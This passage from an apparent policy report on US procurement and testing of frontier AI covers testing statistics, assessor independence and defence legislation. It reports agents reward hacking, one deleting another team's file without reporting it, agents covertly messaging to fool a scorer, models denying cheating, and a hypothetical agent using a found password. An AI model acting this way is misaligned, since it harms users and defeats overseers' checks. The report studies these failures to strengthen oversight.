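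On 30 October, the government refused to release the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the accompanying index, which includes a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified national security information, although The Next Web had reported in August that only the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. Officials may have classified some or all of the framework after that report.

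The index lists 28 messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government has therefore designated at least one model, and it started clearing partners five weeks before it finished the framework. The contents of the framework, the threshold, the names of the covered models and the test results remain secret.

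CAISI has only partly resumed its public reporting. Tillipman cites a Wall Street Journal report, published a week after the order, that officials had told CAISI to stop reporting publicly on its assessments while they implemented the order. In July, NIST published CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Members of Congress asked in August why the reports had stopped, and in November ABC News still described the office as no longer publishing its research.

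Later publications deal with methods. In October, Scale AI released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with the office. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) says the benchmark should help agencies determine the risks of models in that field. On 24 November, the office asked for comments by 22 February on draft guidance about measuring "uplift", the extra help that a model gives its users (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). Good methods will help future testers, but a buyer also needs results, and CAISI does not appear to have published an assessment of any American frontier model since the order.

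Federal offices can read CAISI's 21-page report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they will probably never buy, but they have no recent equivalent for the American models their staff use every day. CAISI found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model about six months older, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Its record on safeguards and security was mixed. NIST (2026) adds that people who run such a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however well these resist hostile prompts.

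### How buying power could make testing compulsory

Tillipman argues that the government can make the voluntary scheme compulsory through its purchases. The government is a very large customer that also writes the rules for its suppliers, and the main frontier developers all want more of its business. She describes three routes: a statute, a formal rule from the executive branch, and the informal preferences of individual buyers.

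She would base a statute on Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires federal agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Companies had to document how well their products complied. Other large customers began to ask for the same documents, and sellers found it cheaper to make one accessible product than two versions. A similar law for frontier models could affect products sold well beyond the government without regulating private sales.

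The comparison works well for the market but less well for the standard. Accessibility requirements are public, so a company can check its product against them and document the results. A developer can't document that its model meets a threshold it isn't allowed to see, so Congress would have to require a public standard, even if the test questions stayed secret. Legislation is still the best route to a lasting gate, because officials can't suspend a statute when it becomes inconvenient. It is also the slowest route, and Tillipman accepts that Congress may never take it.

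The executive branch has already used the second route, a formal rule, to add neutrality and truthfulness terms to AI contracts, and it could add frontier testing the same way. Tillipman notes that FedRAMP became a practical requirement for selling cloud services before Congress made it law. But the suspension of CMMC's outside assessments shows that the executive branch can pause its own requirements just as easily.

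No rule appears to link federal purchases to the new scheme yet. The administration may be waiting until the scheme is established, or it may worry that a compulsory test would slow American companies down, which was the loudest objection to the draft order.

Agencies can informally favour developers that take part in government testing without a new rule. Tillipman distinguishes a floor, which every bidder must meet, from a discriminator, which gives a bidder an advantage in scoring. Suppose an agency buying a coding assistant awards 10 of 100 points for taking part in government testing. One developer takes part and earns 80 of the other 90 points. A rival earns 86 but stays out of the testing, so it loses 90 to 86. If the agency made participation a floor, the rival couldn't win even with a perfect score on everything else. Tillipman thinks a discriminator is often more powerful at first,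 because it changes what companies do before anyone announces a mandate, and that it can later become a floor.

The pressure can also reach developers with no government contract. A contractor that builds a product on someone else's model may have to promise the agency that the model meets certain terms, and will then demand the same promise from the model's developer.

Companies' behaviour fits this argument. OpenAI said within days of the signing that it would give the government early access to covered models, and it worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, according to Forlini. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, described technology companies pitching ideas in August to keep getting federal contracts. But companies had other reasons to cooperate: they could help write the terms, and a working voluntary scheme is a good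 argument against a compulsory one, as Tillipman herself points out. The secrecy adds pressure too. The law firm Latham & Watkins advises developers of models with strong cyber capabilities to expect to engage with the government, because they can't otherwise know whether a model is covered.

It is hard to find out how often agencies already reward participation, since the evidence would be scattered across thousands of solicitations. Pentagon buyers would also have to weigh a preference for tested models against the 30-day target for delivering new ones. If testing runs late, that target gives them a strong reason to go ahead without the results.

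### Why a designation can't serve as a gate

In the coding assistant example, the agency gave 10 points for taking part in testing without asking how the model performed. A buyer who relied on the NSA's designation would make a similar mistake. Tillipman describes the designation as "closer to a classified risk label" than a seal of approval. A covered model is one that could do serious damage in cyberspace, but an agency can't tell from the designation whether the developer has controlled that danger or whether the model is good at the agency's work.

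It is like a sign on the hypothetical radar that warns people not to stand in front of the beam. The sign is useful, but an official needs a different test to find out whether the radar can track a drone at 80 kilometres.

An agency couldn't sensibly base a purchasing rule on the label. If it refused all covered models, it would give up some of the best tools for finding flaws in its own networks. The order directs CISA to help agencies, rural hospitals and community banks get access to covered models where appropriate. If the agency bought only covered models, it would be selecting for the ability to attack computers. An uncovered model isn't necessarily safe either, because the threshold doesn't measure whether a model could invent medical claims or help with a chemical weapon.

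The label would work much better as a trigger for a gate. Before deploying any covered model, an agency could require extra evidence, for example that the safeguards withstand a fixed number of hours of attack by government testers, that outsiders can't steal the weights, and that the agency can cut off the model's access to its networks within minutes. The agency would need to name the official who judges that evidence and decide what happens if a model fails. It would also need a rule for updates, because the order doesn't specify whether a new version of a covered model needs a new assessment.

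### One central tester or several

A good central tester would save agencies a lot of work. The US road safety agency, for example, crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards, so fleet buyers don't have to repeat the tests. Central testing also suits developers. Without it, they would have to give dozens of agencies access to an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, and each extra copy or login would increase the risk of a leak.

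The dangers come from relying on one institution. A developer or politician who wants a favourable result has only one set of officials to win over. A flaw in the benchmark affects every agency that relies on it. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers. A single instruction can also end reporting to everyone, as happened in June when officials told CAISI to stop.

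Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Tillipman accepts confidential test questions but not a secret standard that affects who can sell to the government. A company that loses a contract can usually challenge the agency's published terms and scoring, but it would struggle to challenge a classified benchmark, and the order gives it no right to do so. By contrast, the European Union publishes the criteria its AI Act uses to sort systems into risk levels, as Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) points out.

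The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposed two changes to the order in October. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. The federation proposed that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses, David McNicol's employer, have long-term ties to the agencies that sponsor them. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also proposed that NIST publish criteria for choosing "trusted partners", a term that currently has no public definition.

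Using the research centres seems a good way to catch technical mistakes, and the government could start fairly quickly. The think tank admits that another assessor would add time and cost, which could be a problem if the government has only 30 days. The centres are also much less independent of the government than of developers. The Pentagon sponsors several of them and is a major buyer of frontier models, so it could end up paying the assessor of a product it badly wants to use. Publishing the criteria for trusted partners would make early access fairer, but buyers couldn't use them to judge whether a model is safe.

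Tillipman would instead have CAISI publish common standards and methods, accredited outside assessors run tests in secure facilities, and the NSA supply classified threat details in a confidential annex. Her plan deals better with secrecy, since suppliers, courts and Congress could all see what a result means. It also avoids relying on a single tester. But CAISI would need far more money and legal backing, and someone would have to pay the assessors without letting developers choose friendly ones. To address the payment problem, the Federation of American Scientists proposed in September an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators (*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, 2026).

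I think Tillipman's division is the better long-term design, and that the research centres should be the first assessors because they already exist. Only a few organisations should test for the most dangerous capabilities, because each one needs access to an unprotected model. Two or three would be enough to check one another's work.

An agency can ask for better evidence before any of this is in place. CAISI's evaluations are unclassified, and a developer that has seen the findings on its own model could share them if its agreement with CAISI allows it. Before signing a contract, an agency could require the developer to hand over any CAISI findings on the version for sale or state in writing that CAISI hasn't tested it.

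## What tests can tell a buyer about a frontier model

An agency that receives a developer's test results before signing a contract needs a pass mark to decide whether they are good enough. The test also has to measure the failures the agency cares about, with enough trials to tell a good model from one that passed by chance. Two sets of results from late 2026 give a fair idea of what current tests can offer.

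### How often agents cheat

The AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests covering 17 benchmarks, on 1 December 2026. For an agency that wants to let a model work unattended, the most important benchmark is the one for reward hacking, in which an agent games the checks on a task instead of doing it properly. Gray Swan reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

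The scenarios in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) take place in 11 environments. Gray Swan runs each variant five times, for a total of at least 125 runs per model. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent, told to free up space in a shared store of software files, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A check of free space alone would have counted that as a success.

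OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. If an agency set a limit of 5%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 would pass with 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon would fail with 8.0%. But the margin of error for Opus 5.5 extends from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the test can't show that its true rate is below the limit. The results are good enough to exclude a model like xAI's Grok 4.7, which cheated in about half its runs, but too imprecise to distinguish between the better models.

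An average can also hide the figure the agency needs. A model that never cheated in 24 of 25 scenarios and always cheated in the last would average 4%, but an agency whose work resembled that last scenario would have bought a model that cheats every time. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so a buyer can at least look at the results for the environments closest to its own work.

A buyer would need a separate limit for each hazard, because a good score on cheating is weak evidence about the others. In indirect prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Google's models resisted this best. Two versions of Gemini 4 had about a 2% chance of giving way within 15 attacks, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5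 Super VL had a 94.3% chance.

The limit would also need a definition. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, compares estimates of cheating by AI agents in cybersecurity tests. NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs from one benchmark, another study in 3.4% of successful runs, and Kouremetis in 37.1% of successful runs. Some of the gap probably comes from what each audit counted and how closely the auditors looked. A contract that allowed "no more than 1% cheating" without defining cheating or how to check for it would lead to disputes.

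### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with one original and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

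On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues then gave credit for a family of four variants only if the model got all of them right on repeated attempts, and the five models' average fell to 85.8%. When one success in several attempts was enough, all five scored 100%, so they could do every task in the exam, but not reliably.

An official deciding at a gate whether to let a model work on its own needs the consistency figure, because approval covers thousands of attempts and many jobs involve a chain of steps. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a 20-step job correctly only 54% of the time. The same distinction applied to the invented radar, which passed Milestone B by tracking a drone just once at 80 kilometres but had to run 400 hours between failures before the Air Force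 would start production.

For dangerous capabilities, the buyer should look at the chance that a model succeeds at least once in several attempts. If a model gives working instructions for a pathogen in one attempt out of four, the three failures do not make it safe, because an attacker can keep trying.

Google's researchers kept only original questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the exam is harder for models than a typical day's office work, and the 86% does not predict how a model will do there. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, lists misjudged positions and directions (31%) and miscounted objects (23%) among the errors. Such errors matter far more for a model that reads drone video and proposes targets than for one that drafts letters.

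### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a model gets through every trial without a failure. The buyer can work out how bad it might still be. If the model fails on a fraction p of tasks, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided the trials are independent. The buyer looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

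The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call 3/n a 95% upper bound because, if the true failure rate were higher, the test would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible at a million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 2.4% | 24,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
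| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A million tasks a day is plausible for a platform as widely used as GenAI.mil. Whether 1,000 daily failures are acceptable depends on the task, since a clumsy sentence is a nuisance but a supply plan that omits blood could kill people. Demonstrating the limit in the earlier Army example, one critical omission in 200 plans, would take about 600 plans with no critical omissions.

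Perfect scores on small tests are less impressive than they look. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) proposed measuring a model's reliability by the hardest benchmark on which it scores 100%. The benchmarks had 100 to 274 questions each, so a model could get a perfect score on the largest and still have a failure rate of about 1%.

Requiring zero failures can also rule out good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the buyer's limit, would still fail at least once in 3,000 trials about a quarter of the time. The buyer could instead run about 4,750 trials and allow one failure, which supports the same 0.1% claim, but it has to choose the rule before testing starts. A model that fails exactly 0.1% of the time has a one in 20 chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, so a developer that could quietly run the test 14 times would have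 about an even chance of passing at least once.

### How the assumptions fail

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble the real work, that graders notice every failure, and that the buyer uses the same model in the same way afterwards. All four assumptions are doubtful in tests of AI agents.

Repeating 25 scenarios 120 times each gives 3,000 trials, but if a model always cheats in some scenarios and never in others, the repeats add almost no information. The effective sample size is then closer to 25, and the upper bound on the cheating rate is closer to 12%.

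Humanity's First Exam offers some evidence that errors cluster in this way. If a model had an independent 3% chance of error on each answer and needed 16 correct answers to pass a family (four attempts at each of four variants), it would pass about 61% of families. The best models passed nearly 86%, so their errors must have been concentrated in certain questions. A buyer can look for the tasks where the model is weak and avoid using it for them, but finding them requires testing many different tasks.

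Agents that work together can also influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. An agency that tested one agent at a time and then deployed 500 together could see far more cheating than its tests predicted.

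AI agents in separate trials may find ways to communicate. Faisal reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board during a cybersecurity test in which they were supposed to be isolated from one another. They were looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer.

Graders also miss failures. If they catch only half, 3,000 apparently clean trials support an upper bound of 0.2% on the failure rate, not 0.1%. They may catch fewer than half on long tasks. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes 169 agent logs with a median length of over a million characters. A typical log contained a single cheating command among hundreds of ordinary ones. Meta's researchers asked leading models to find the cheating commands, and the best scored about 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false alarms.

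A better approach is to plant loopholes in the task and use software to detect when an agent exploits them. Efroni (2026) describes such tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, and argues that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. The software can reliably count how often agents use the planted loopholes, but it won't catch an agent that cheats in some other way.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are in a test.

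### How this differs from testing a weapon

AI testers have one large advantage over weapon testers, because they can afford to run many trials. The Air Force plans to buy 25 Sentinel missiles for development and testing. By the same rule, even 25 flawless launches could not rule out a failure rate as high as about 12%, and nobody will pay for 3,000 launches. Weapon testers also rely on engineering knowledge, since they know roughly how a rocket motor fails and can test its parts separately. Nobody understands a frontier model's failures that well, so a buyer has to rely more on the number of trials.

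The count is useful only if the tasks tested resemble the tasks the system will be given. The invented radar has one job, and testers can name most of the conditions that might interfere with it, such as rain, dust, jamming and birds. A general-purpose model's tasks are harder to list, because it may be given a spreadsheet and an intercepted message on the same day. The practical answer is to approve the model for one use at a time and draw the trials at random from the past work of the office that will use it. This comes much closer to meeting the assumption behind the arithmetic than a general benchmark does.

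New versions also come quickly. Gray Swan's newest reports, dated between 10 and 18 November 2026, cover five models from two developers. Results differ a lot within a family. The Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%, over three times as often as Opus 5.5. If a person needs ten minutes to check each trial, 3,000 trials take 500 hours, or about three months of one person's time. The developer may have replaced the model by then. Four people could finish in about three weeks, just within the Pentagon's 30-day target. For a minor update, the agency could rerun a smaller set of the hardest cases and keep the full test for larger changes.

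The result also depends on the software around the model. The agent that deleted another team's file could do so only because somebody had given it permission to delete files in a shared store. Kelly and colleagues limited their exam to single questions and answers so that it would measure the model and not its tools. That is sensible for comparing models, but an agency is buying the whole system and should test it with the tools, permissions and instructions its staff will use. The agency can also often remove a danger by withdrawing a permission, without waiting for the developer to retrain the model.

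Finally, a model, unlike a radar, can memorise its test if the questions leak into its training data. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, and Google has withheld 432 of the 544 questions in its exam. Privacy protects the test, but it also prevents a buyer from checking whether the questions resemble its own work. An agency that writes its own questions and keeps them secret can protect the test and make sure the questions resemble its work. Tests also become less informative as models improve. Google is running a public competition until 15 December to find new everyday questions that current models get wrong.

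### What a buyer can see

Staff can gather the cheapest evidence by giving the model real tasks, counting the errors and reporting anything odd. They will find failures that no tester thought of. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. The largest named category is overeagerness (43%), and the project rates 3.4% of the incidents as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. These are unverified complaints, sorted by an AI model, and they can't be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody knows how many tasks went well. An agency could calculate its own rate because it knows how many tasks its staff have run.

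Staff who use a model see its results but not how it got them. Internal records fill some of that gap. A log of an agent's commands would show the deleted file, and the developer's training records could show whether the model had been trained on the test. A buyer should routinely ask for its own agents' logs, since it may need them after an accident. But as the HackBench results suggest, a buyer can have a million characters of log without knowing what is in them. Key AI companies have promised outside evaluators access to their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the same problem about that access.

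Most public safety data comes from developers' own reports. A developer knows its model best and can test it in ways that most outsiders can't, but it also chooses the tests and decides what to publish. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

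Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the published tests.

A buyer can ask for claims it can check, even though it can't fix the science of testing. The developer should state which version it tested and with what software, how many trials it ran, how many different situations they covered, how graders looked for failures, and how many times it ran the whole test. An honest developer could fit this on one page. "Cheated in none of 3,000 runs" and "cheated in none of 25 situations, each repeated 120 times" may describe the same test, but an official would react to them differently.

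### Whether the government has the people

Someone in the agency has to read and interpret that page. Recent evidence on government expertise is patchy and mostly concerns particular offices, such as the Pentagon's responsible AI office, its independent weapon testers and CAISI, all of which are short of staff or money. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of both current testing and the way the United States governs new risks.

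The UK's AI Security Institute shows some of what a better-funded government tester can do. It tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when the testers asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). An agency without specialists might well have looked at the scores, asked the models whether they had followed the rules, and believed them.

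Most agencies don't need their own institute. I think three people could do most of the testing for a single use: one who knows the job well enough to recognise a bad answer, one who understands the statistics, and one who can run the software and read the logs. The first is the hardest to replace, because no outside tester knows which mistakes a particular office must avoid. But even three people are a lot for a small agency, and the government already struggles to hire people with the other two skills.

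### Outside assessors as a substitute

Agencies could pay private assessors instead. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, though many people question the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

Gray Swan illustrates the second concern. It pays for its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. There is no sign that this has affected its results, and it has published poor scores for some very large companies. Still, a firm that hopes to sell to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

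The rules meant to keep assessors independent have gaps. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessors, has a standard for independent testing called AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard lets an assessor's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. It also points out that an assessor may go easy on a developer to be invited back. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluations will create meaningful oversight.

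The fear of losing access is probably the most serious of these problems, and a government buyer is well placed to reduce it. If the contract requires the developer to admit whichever assessor the agency chooses, the developer can't punish a harsh report by refusing that assessor access to the next version. The agency should also pay the assessor directly and ask about job offers as well as past employment. An assessor with private clients will still feel some pressure, because it will want access for its other work. The federally funded research centres would have less of this problem.

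Cotra's more basic objection is that people are talking about auditing before the science is ready for it. An auditor can confirm that a company followed a method, but that is of little use if the method doesn't measure the danger. This is a strong argument against relying on an assessor's certificate that a frontier model will never escape human control. It is much weaker against narrower claims, such as how often a model leaves something critical out of a supply plan, because people can check the plans.

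Assessors also can't replace all of the buyer's own technical insight. In the Ajax programme, people failed to collect evidence, to understand it and to pass it on. An assessor can collect and explain evidence, but can't make an official read an unfavourable report or delay a launch. Before the assessor starts, the agency should name the person who will receive the full report and have that person write down which result would stop the purchase.

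## What Congress has required and proposed for military AI suppliers

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to assess its most widely used AI systems by January 2028, but the law doesn't block purchases of systems that do badly. A Senate bill from October 2026 would make large AI suppliers tell the Pentagon quickly about thefts, security flaws and worrying behaviour in their models. Three broader proposals would let the government block a dangerous model for every customer. None of these proposals is law.

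### What the 2026 defence act requires

The National Defense Authorization Act sets Pentagon policy each year. Congress treats it as a bill that must pass, so members attach many other measures to it. Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026, which was signed in December 2025.

The most relevant provision is section 1533, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) reproduces in full. It requires the Secretary of Defense to create a team from across the department to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures and security requirements.

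| Deadline | What the Pentagon must do |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Choose offices to lead on particular uses of AI |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing all major AI systems |
| 31 December 2030 | Close the team and pass its duties to a successor |

The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of completing each of the first four steps. It doesn't have to tell the public, so outsiders can't easily check whether it met the June deadline for the team.

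A "major" system has at least 500 users in the department each year, supports military operations or ordinary office functions, and affects an information system whose failure would do serious harm. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. A targeting tool for 40 analysts would be exempt from the compulsory assessments, even though a popular tool for personnel records could require them.

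Section 1533 sets no pass mark for its assessments and attaches no consequence to a bad result. The assessments are compulsory for systems the Pentagon already has, but for models it is considering buying, the team only has to write guidelines. The closest thing to a gate is a duty to develop processes for the "submission, review, and approval of use cases". The team could use those processes to require approval before a model moves from drafting letters to ranking targets, but Congress left that choice to the Pentagon.

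CDAO is also an awkward choice to lead the team, because it signed the four frontier AI agreements and has orders to deliver new models within 30 days of release. The required members do not include DOT&E, the independent weapon test office, although the Secretary can add it. The framework must include procedures for using other agencies' assessments, which could reduce the dependence on CDAO's own judgement. The Pentagon could therefore accept CAISI's results if CAISI shared them.

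Basumallik and colleagues accept that Congress had a reason to avoid fixed thresholds, which could soon become outdated and be hard to change. They are more critical of the undefined terms and the long timetable. At one new model a month, the Pentagon could deploy about 18 models between the act's passage and the framework's deadline.

### Security rules and a ban by country

Section 1513 could change suppliers' obligations more. It requires a security framework for AI that covers threats such as insiders, tampering and poisoned training data. The Pentagon must then apply the framework to AI contractors through its procurement rules or a similar mechanism. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for the provision, argues in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that this gives suppliers a commercial reason to design for security from the start.

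That may be right, but the benefit depends on how strictly the Pentagon writes and checks the rules. Congress told it to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down, and Secretary Hegseth's January strategy strongly favours speed. The framework is also supposed to build on existing schemes, including CMMC, whose outside assessments the Pentagon suspended in July. A status report to Congress was due on 16 June. Section 1512 required a separate review of the department's AI security policies by the end of August, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*.

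Section 1532 of the act bars the Pentagon from buying or using AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, or from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea more generally, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The Secretary can grant waivers for research and some national security work. The ban depends on where a model comes from, regardless of how reliably it behaves.

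Section 1535 deals with more advanced AI. By 31 January 2027, a committee of senior officials, which has no dedicated staff or budget, must send Congress a policy for evaluating and adopting such systems. At the end of June, three months after the deadline for creating the committee, Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign that it existed.

### The unfinished 2027 act

The next defence act could add reporting duties. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. The act does not appear to have become law by early December, so its provisions could still change.

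A House subcommittee proposed a programme for reporting, tracking and fixing AI incidents in the Pentagon. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls it the first of its kind and says it includes protected disclosures, though other details are vague. Protecting disclosures could matter a lot, since staff in the Ajax programme often held back their concerns.

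The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, from the same subcommittee, would authorise regional test hubs and a central list of test facilities, including university and private ones. This could ease the shortage of places to test AI if the Pentagon also finds people to run the tests.

Both chambers' bills would also change who controls technical data. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) objects that the government would get broad rights over everything a contractor delivers unless the contractor proved otherwise with clear and convincing evidence. Such rights might let one government office share an AI developer's test report with another, but developers might respond by handing over less.

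### What the Banks-Gillibrand bill would make suppliers report

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. According to Vincent, the bill would give the Pentagon 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to further conditions.

A covered supplier would have to disclose:

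- its security policies and practices, and who has access to its models' weights and training
- suspected incidents that materially affect the technology's security, integrity or availability
- any unauthorised access to its models or data, and any theft or sabotage
- past cases in which its models evaded safeguards, acted without a prompt or behaved in other worrying ways.

The supplier would certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete. It would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. It would have to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour within seven days of discovering that the problem was material.

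In June, Gillibrand had proposed similar limits of three and seven days in the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026). According to Defense One, that bill would also require the Pentagon to tell Congress 15 days before using AI in certain high-consequence operations or, in some circumstances, within 48 hours afterwards. The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee.

The $100 million threshold could exclude more suppliers than it appears to. If it applied to money committed rather than contract ceilings, none of the Pentagon's four agreements with frontier developers would have met it at the start. A developer whose model reaches the Pentagon inside another company's product might also be excluded, unless the rules cover subcontractors.

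### One incident on the bill's clocks

Suppose the bill is law and a developer has a $150 million contract for an agent that plans Army supply convoys. On Wednesday 10 February 2027, the agent can't open a database it needs. It finds an administrator's password in an old file and uses it to finish the plan, and nobody notices.

At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March, an engineer discovers that an intruder has used the same password to copy some of the model's weights. The developer has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to tell the Pentagon. On Friday, engineers tracing the theft discover what the agent did in February. They argue for ten days about whether it was a serious problem or an isolated oddity, and on 15 March they decide that it was material. The developer must report the agent's actions by 22 March, 40 days after they happened. If the last certification was on 15 January, the next is due by 15 April.

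The Pentagon hears about the theft quickly but about the agent's behaviour much later, because the reporting period for the behaviour begins only when the developer decides it is material. A developer that rarely reads its logs would learn less and could report even later. This weakness is hard to avoid, since a company can't report what it doesn't know, but the rules could require regular log searches and set a time limit for deciding what is material.

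The definition may take years to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still had not settled what counts as a reportable "critical" incident. The Pentagon could save some time by listing examples, such as an AI agent using a password nobody gave it.

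On 22 March the Army has a report and 24 days until the next certification. Vincent describes no duty to pause the agent, withhold a payment or make a new decision about the contract. The Army might do any of these if its contract allows, or it might file the report and do nothing more. Britain's Ministry of Defence had many reports about Ajax, but they did not ensure that it acted. Congress could make such reports a gate by barring the Pentagon from extending a contract while a serious report is open, unless a named official accepts the risk in writing.

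### Arguments over the reporting duties

Gillibrand says the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place". Banks emphasises espionage and says the reports would give the Pentagon the visibility to stop insider threats. Vincent explains that the bill would also use the Pentagon's buying power to enforce some standards before Congress regulates the whole industry.

Businesses usually object that extra conditions drive commercial companies away from defence work. The Chamber of Commerce makes this argument against a separate proposal to restrict share buybacks by Pentagon contractors. The objection is weaker against a form due every 90 days, because a company with a $100 million deal can afford to complete it.

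A better objection is that a developer that fears the treatment Anthropic received would have a reason to withhold information by deciding that very little of it is material. The Pentagon would also be collecting a detailed list of each supplier's weaknesses, which would be a target for foreign spies.

The bill remains a proposal, though parts of it could pass as part of the 2027 defence act. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks describes working on similar reporting duties for that act. A weaker version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would require the Pentagon to issue voluntary guidance on insider threats.

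### Three proposals to regulate every customer's models

A contract affects only what the government buys, but three proposals in Congress would cover frontier developers whether or not they sell to the Pentagon. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| | Main approach | Status in early December 2026 |
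|---|---|---|
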